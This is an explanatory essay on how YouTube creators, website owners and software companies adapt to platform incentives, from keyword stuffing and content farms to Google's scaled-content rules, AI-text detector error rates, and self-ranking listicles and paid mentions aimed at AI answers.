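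After advertisers boycotted YouTube in 2017 over hateful videos, the platform also raised the requirements for its partner program, which gives creators a share of advertising income. It removed existing partners who had too few subscribers. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, compared German creators just below the new threshold with those just above it. If the threshold is 1,000 subscribers, a creator with 990 is probably much like one with 1,010, except that only the second still gets paid. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, does not require the two groups to follow parallel trends, but its results apply only to creators near the threshold.

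Creators who lost their partner status uploaded less often, and the quality and variety of their videos fell, even though they could still post and viewers could still find them. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues argue that lost income alone can't explain the pattern of responses across types of creators, and that some were also discouraged by the loss of status. This is plausible for small channels, which earn little from advertising. If they are right, a platform can't predict how creators will react to a new rule from its effect on their income alone.

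These reactions are much stronger than newspapers' reactions to Facebook's demotion of news. Newspapers kept posting links to articles they had already written, whereas YouTube creators had to make a new video for each upload, with less to gain from it. The size of the cut in exposure matters less than whether the remaining audience still makes the work worthwhile. Similarly, in the experiment on a short-video app, creators who received more than three times their usual exposure uploaded only about 6% more.

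Advertising can also affect the topics creators choose. Kerkhof, whose work Abou El-Komboz and colleagues summarize, found in 2022 that YouTube creators who put more advertising in their videos became less likely to duplicate mainstream content. She attributes this to competition. A football fan annoyed by the ads on one channel can switch to many others, but a chess fan may have no alternative, so a creator who wants to show more ads has a reason to move from football to chess. Sun and Zhu had found the opposite in 2013 among bloggers, who improved their posts but shifted toward popular topics when they began to receive a share of advertising income. The two results are compatible if the bloggers' popular topics were less crowded than YouTube's. In that case, paying creators from advertising would increase variety only once a platform's mainstream topics were crowded.

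## How websites adapted to search engines and AI answers

Website owners adjusted their pages to suit search engines long before AI systems began writing answers. In *Prediction*, the search consultant Lily Ray (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which someone finds a way to influence the rankings, others copy it until it is widespread, and the search engine builds systems to stop it.

### From keyword stuffing to content farms

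Early tricks exploited what search engines measured, and Google's spam policies still ban many of them. Keyword stuffing, or repeating search words until the text sounds unnatural, works on a ranker that counts matching words. Hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, adds matching words without annoying readers. Link spam works on a ranker that treats each link as a vote for the page it leads to, so site owners buy links, trade them or post them in forum comments.

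Content farms published large numbers of pages on topics people were searching for. They paid freelancers small sums per page and earned money from advertisements. The pages included the right search terms but often contained little information. Google's Panda update demoted many of these sites in 2011.

### Evidence from archived web pages

In the student ranking contests, writers copied the top-ranked text. Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland looked for the same behavior on the real web in *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020). They took 9,986 pages that scored well for 200 searches in a 2009 copy of the web, and retrieved 2008 versions of those pages from the Internet Archive. They then ranked each month's versions with a standard formula based on how often the search words appeared.

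Pages that rose to first place after ranking lower for at least three months had become more similar to the previous month's top-ranked page. Between 2008 and 2009, pages also began using the search words more often and, in most monthly comparisons, a narrower vocabulary. Raifer and colleagues had seen the same changes in their students' texts.

Some of this could happen without anyone trying to rank higher. The researchers chose pages that scored well in 2009, so earlier versions would tend to score lower even if owners edited at random. Suppose 100 pages each use a search word four times, and a year later half use it five times and half use it three times. If someone then selects the 50 pages that use the word most, all 50 will have used it less a year earlier.

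Few pages held first place for more than a few months, but this turnover is weak evidence of fierce competition because the archive had only about three versions of the average page for all of 2008. The leading page would often have been missing from the archive the next month, and another would have taken its place even if nobody had edited anything. Vasilisky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that owners were competing for these searches. Their data fit the idea that website owners copy winners, but the contests with planted texts are much better evidence of copying.

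### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Generative AI made it almost free to produce articles the way content farms did. Google first judged this content by how it was made. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller said in April 2022 that machine-written text counted as automatically generated content and therefore broke Google's rules. In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Sullivan and Nelson (2023) wrote on Google's behalf that appropriate use of AI was allowed, as long as its main purpose was not to manipulate rankings.

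Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against scaled content abuse, meaning generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. The rule applies whether people, software or both produce the pages. Google's examples include using AI to make many pages that add nothing for users, stitching together text from other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

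A rule about purpose is harder to evade than a rule about automation, because a publisher can disguise AI text with light editing. But Google has to infer a publisher's purpose from its pages, and it has published no limit on how many pages a publisher can make or how fast. A limit would encourage publishers to stay just below it, but without one, an honest publisher can't be sure how many pages are too many.

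Google enforces the rule with an automated system, which can demote a site without notice, and with human reviewers, who notify the owner and allow an appeal. Rijo explains that a site can also lose the right to show Google's ads, and that Google Ads rejects ads that link to sites Google's reviewers have removed from search. In strategic classification terms, these penalties raise the expected cost of gaming, provided that Google catches it often enough.

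Mass-producing articles could fail even before this rule existed. In November 2023, the marketer Jake Ward described using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for the startup Causal, on the same topics as another site's spreadsheet tutorials. He claimed 3.6 million visits. But Causal's traffic fell 69%, from about 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000 by the middle of December. The October figure predates Ward's announcement, so the attention it attracted can't explain the whole fall.

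### Why AI-written pages are hard to count

AI could write a large share of new web pages while searchers see few of them, so a count of what publishers produce is a poor measure of what people read. In 2024, Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management at Google, projected that the company's changes would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. Google could meet that target if such pages fell from 10% of results to 6%, even if their number on the web doubled.

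Both kinds of count usually depend on a program that detects AI text, and the program's errors affect each kind differently. Suppose a detector misses 20% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| | New pages | Top search results |
|---|---|---|
| Pages checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pages written by AI | 400 | 20 |
| AI pages flagged | 320 | 16 |
| Human pages flagged by mistake | 30 | 49 |
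| Share flagged | 35% | 6.5% |
| True share | 40% | 2% |

The detector underestimates the share of AI pages among new pages and reports more than three times the true share among search results. AI pages are actually 20 times as common among new pages as among search results, but the detector's figures put the ratio at about five.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct the flagged share. With a false alarm rate f and a miss rate m, the true share is (flagged share − f)/(1 − f − m). For the search results above, this is (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.02, or 2%. But when AI pages are rare, a small error in the assumed rates can change the result a lot. A researcher who assumed a false alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would get 0.7%, about a third of the true figure.

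The error rates also change as AI writers improve. If the miss rate in the example rose from 20% to 50%, the detector would flag 23% of new pages instead of 35%, and AI writing would seem to be declining when it had only become harder to detect. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, describes work at Google on why AI spam is becoming harder to catch and why filters that check only a page's content may no longer be enough.

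### Extending the rules to AI answers

Google released four spam updates between March and September 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. These updates refresh the systems that detect violations of its spam policies. More frequent updates don't necessarily mean that there was more spam or that the updates removed it. At an event in Barcelona that autumn, Google's Gary Illyes said that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam.

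On May 15, 2026, Google stated that its spam policies also apply to AI-written responses in its search engine. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, this clarified existing rules rather than adding new ones. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A company can therefore break the rules by publishing a misleading page to influence the AI's answer, even if the page never ranks highly.

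Google's guidance to publishers on AI content describes AI as useful for research and for adding structure to original work. On October 1, 2026, Google added that checking facts by hand before publication is critical. Google also now treats invented authors, with AI-generated portraits or false credentials, as a sign of a low-quality page.

In December 2026, Google described similar protections for Discover, its personalized feed of articles. Citing Google's slides, Southern (2026) reports in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* that Discover uses signals that Search developed against "AI slop", or low-quality AI content. A separate check filters out items that are low-quality or violate policy. A publisher can reach a large audience through Discover because it shows articles to people who haven't searched for anything. Since the signals are shared, a site that Google's search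 systems identify as slop may lose that audience too. The slides don't show how much AI content still gets through.

### Why companies ranked themselves first

A company that sells help desk software can publish an article called "The 10 best help desk tools in 2026" and put its own product at the top. Marketers call this a self-promotional listicle. Ray explains in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that few companies used to publish these lists because the bias would embarrass them in front of readers. Companies that did therefore faced little competition for searches such as "best help desk software".

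AI answers made the lists more attractive to companies. A person who reads a ranking on the company's blog can see who wrote it and discount it. Someone who reads an AI answer may see only the recommendation, so the company risks less of its reputation. In the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues, users eventually noticed gaming, and this kept quality up. An answer engine that hides where a claim came from removes that pressure.

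The tactic was also easy to copy and refine. Ray found in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* that ChatGPT often adds the current year to its searches, so companies put "2026" in the titles of their lists, sometimes without updating the text. Some companies agreed to include each other in their lists.

Growth Memo's *Has Google demoted listicles* cites research in which lists of all kinds, including those by independent reviewers, made up 43.8% of 26,283 web addresses that ChatGPT used as sources. Ray found 184 pages on which 146 brands ranked their own products, and estimated from traffic records that publication of such pages rose sharply in 2025. The growth may look steeper than it was, because she drew the pages from recent AI answers. Search engines and answer engines both favor recent pages for "best" queries, so her sample would miss older lists that had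 dropped out of use.

Business software companies used the tactic most. PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026) describes a study by the consultant Kevin Indig in which a list by a brand or seller appeared in the top ten results for 46.2% of business software searches, compared with 6.2% in travel and 3.3% in food. Companies often use search engines to research software they might buy, and software firms employ people to write for those buyers.

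### Losses in Google Search

In January 2026, several well-known software companies suddenly lost visibility in Google's search results, although Google had announced no update. Ray examined some of them and counted the lists in which they ranked themselves first. The losses in the table come from an index that estimates how prominently a site appears in search. The other columns cover the company's blog or guides.

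| Loss of search visibility | Self-ranking lists | Articles | Lists as a share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 191 | about 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 228 | 2,780 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 76 | 1,980 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 267 | 2,790 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 340 | 7,700 | 4.4% |
| 29% | 10 | 1,700 | 0.6% |

In the table, sites with more lists did not tend to lose more, as one might expect if the lists caused the losses. Lists made up 0.6% of articles at both the site that lost the most and the site that lost the least. Six sites are too few to rule out a relationship, and Google may react to something these counts don't measure.

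Many of the sites had other problems too, such as adding content quickly, refreshing dates without changing the articles, or misusing the code that produces star ratings in search results. Ray ran several articles through an AI detector, which classified all of them as AI-written with 100% confidence. She also found sites that had lost visibility without publishing many self-ranking lists. Because she started with sites that had lost visibility, her examples can't show how many companies published such lists and kept their rankings.

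Indig compared the results of 2,400 searches in January and August. Lists of all kinds held first place in 18.9% to 20.2% of searches in January and 15.1% to 15.6% in August (the ranges reflect uncertainty about what counts as a list). But he estimated that 62% of the lists published by sellers had gained traffic since January, and that the median page had gained 38%.

These gains may be overstated. If Indig selected the sellers' lists from the August results, he would have missed pages that Google had already removed, which would make the lists seem to have done better than they did. Both sets of findings could also be correct if Google demoted companies that mass-produced lists and left most others alone, such as those with a single list on their blogs.

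### When an AI cites a company but recommends its rivals

A brand gains much less from being cited in an AI answer than from being recommended in it. In research from 2025 that Ray cites, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. Most people who read the answer will see which brands it recommends without opening its sources.

Ray therefore measured citations and recommendations separately. She collected AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, for 100 searches such as "best survey software" on three dates between April and June 2026. About 80 of the searches produced a summary. These summaries cited 323 self-ranking lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

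For "best help desk software", the summary cited a list by Pylon, which ranked itself first. The summary recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were all on that list, but not Pylon. The recommended brands were usually established ones with many links and mentions on other sites. Ray concludes that Google has separated what it cites from what it recommends, and that a small company's list may count in favor of its competitors.

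The 69% figure doesn't show that publishing a list harms a company, since a little-known company might have been left out even more often without one. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a comparison based on 10,000 web addresses that AI systems cited. When an AI cited a company's own list, it mentioned the company in 39% of answers and recommended it in 7%, compared with 19% and 4% otherwise.

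An AI is more likely to cite a company's list when the company is relevant to the question, so some of the difference in this comparison would exist even if the list had no influence. Neither study can show what would have happened to the same company without its list.

A company may benefit from publishing a list even if the list helps its rivals. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI for help desk software. Without its list, a small company gets 40 recommendations and a large rival gets 600. With the list, the small company gets 70 and the rival gets 650. The rival gains more, but the small company still reaches 30 more potential customers. It loses out only if the extra praise for its rival draws away more buyers than that.

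Established brands may do well in AI answers because engines count their links and mentions, or because they sell better products that more people write about. Ray's comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations. There were also exceptions, such as the payroll company Paylocity, which Google's summary left out even though its link profile was comparable to those of the recommended HR software brands. If engines rely mainly on reputation, that makes them harder to game but also makes good new products harder to discover.

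Recommendations can also change within a conversation. *62% Of AI Brand Recommendations Vanish After One Buyer Question* (Jarboe, 2026) reports data from the firm Clovion on how often brands drop out when a buyer asks a further question. A company that monitors only the first answer may therefore overestimate how often AI tools still recommend it by the end of a conversation. The gap between the sources AI tools cite and the brands they recommend also extends beyond self-ranking lists. *AI Tools Recommend Brands But Cite Other Sites, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) describes a report in which AI tools often recommended brands while citing other companies' websites.

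### The reported 38% fall in citations

By October 2026, Google's summaries were apparently citing self-ranking lists less as well. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that when the summaries did cite such a list, they left the company that wrote it out of their recommendations 83% of the time, up from 69% in June. If the 38% fall is also measured from June, then for every 100 lists the summaries cited in June, they cited 62 in October, and the number of companies recommended alongside their own lists fell from 31 to about 11.

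A fall in citations doesn't by itself show that Google targeted these lists, because total citations may have fallen too. The same is true of an earlier fall at ChatGPT, where citations of lists dropped by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*. Suppose ChatGPT cited 300 lists among 1,000 pages in December, and 210 lists in January. If it still cited 1,000 pages in January, the share of lists fell from 30% to 21%. If it cited only 770, the share fell only to 27%. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia and Reddit took over the share that lists lost, which suggests that ChatGPT did shift its citations from lists to other sources.

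A new model can also change which sources AI answers cite, even without a policy on lists. In January, Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews. Clearscope's *Bad News* found declines around that time across several types of content, which suggests a broader change in the system. Indig cites data from the tracking firm Peec that show no demotion of self-ranking lists among the sources used by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI products. This conflicts with Ray's later finding unless the change came after Peec's measurements or mainly affected the business software searches she studied.

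Much of this evidence comes from people who sell related services. Consultants like Ray, who help companies recover from Google's penalties, benefit when companies worry about those penalties. Agencies that sell generative engine optimization benefit when companies believe they can influence AI answers. The data also come mostly from commercial tools that estimate traffic and sample AI answers, not from Google's own records. Ray has described her method in detail, including her use of an AI model to collect the answers, which makes her results easier to check. But a set of 100 searches for business software can't support conclusions about medical advice or restaurants.

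An agency with 100 clients could provide better evidence by having a random half delete their self-ranking lists, then comparing how often AI answers recommended each group. The agency would need to randomize companies rather than individual pages, because Google may judge a site by all its pages.

### From self-praise to paid mentions

Some companies have already pulled back from this tactic. Shopify, which had published more than 100 articles calling itself the best e-commerce platform for various purposes, seems to be removing many of them. But according to Southern (2026), in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*, the tactic was still common enough in November 2026 for Google's marketing account to urge marketing chiefs to stop using it.

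Other companies now pay to appear in lists on other people's sites. Ray reports that several firms openly sell such placements as a way to influence AI answers, and that the placements are usually not labeled as paid. This is predictable if answer engines give more weight to what others write about a brand than to what it writes about itself. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a measure encourages improvement only if it is hard enough to game. Independent recommendations met that condition while companies had to earn them with a good product, but a market in paid mentions makes them easier to fake.

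Google's rules ban paid links that pass on ranking credit. An AI can pick up a brand's name from a page that doesn't link to the brand, so that ban doesn't cover every paid mention. The broader rule against manipulating AI answers could cover the rest, but Google would first have to identify which recommendations were paid for.
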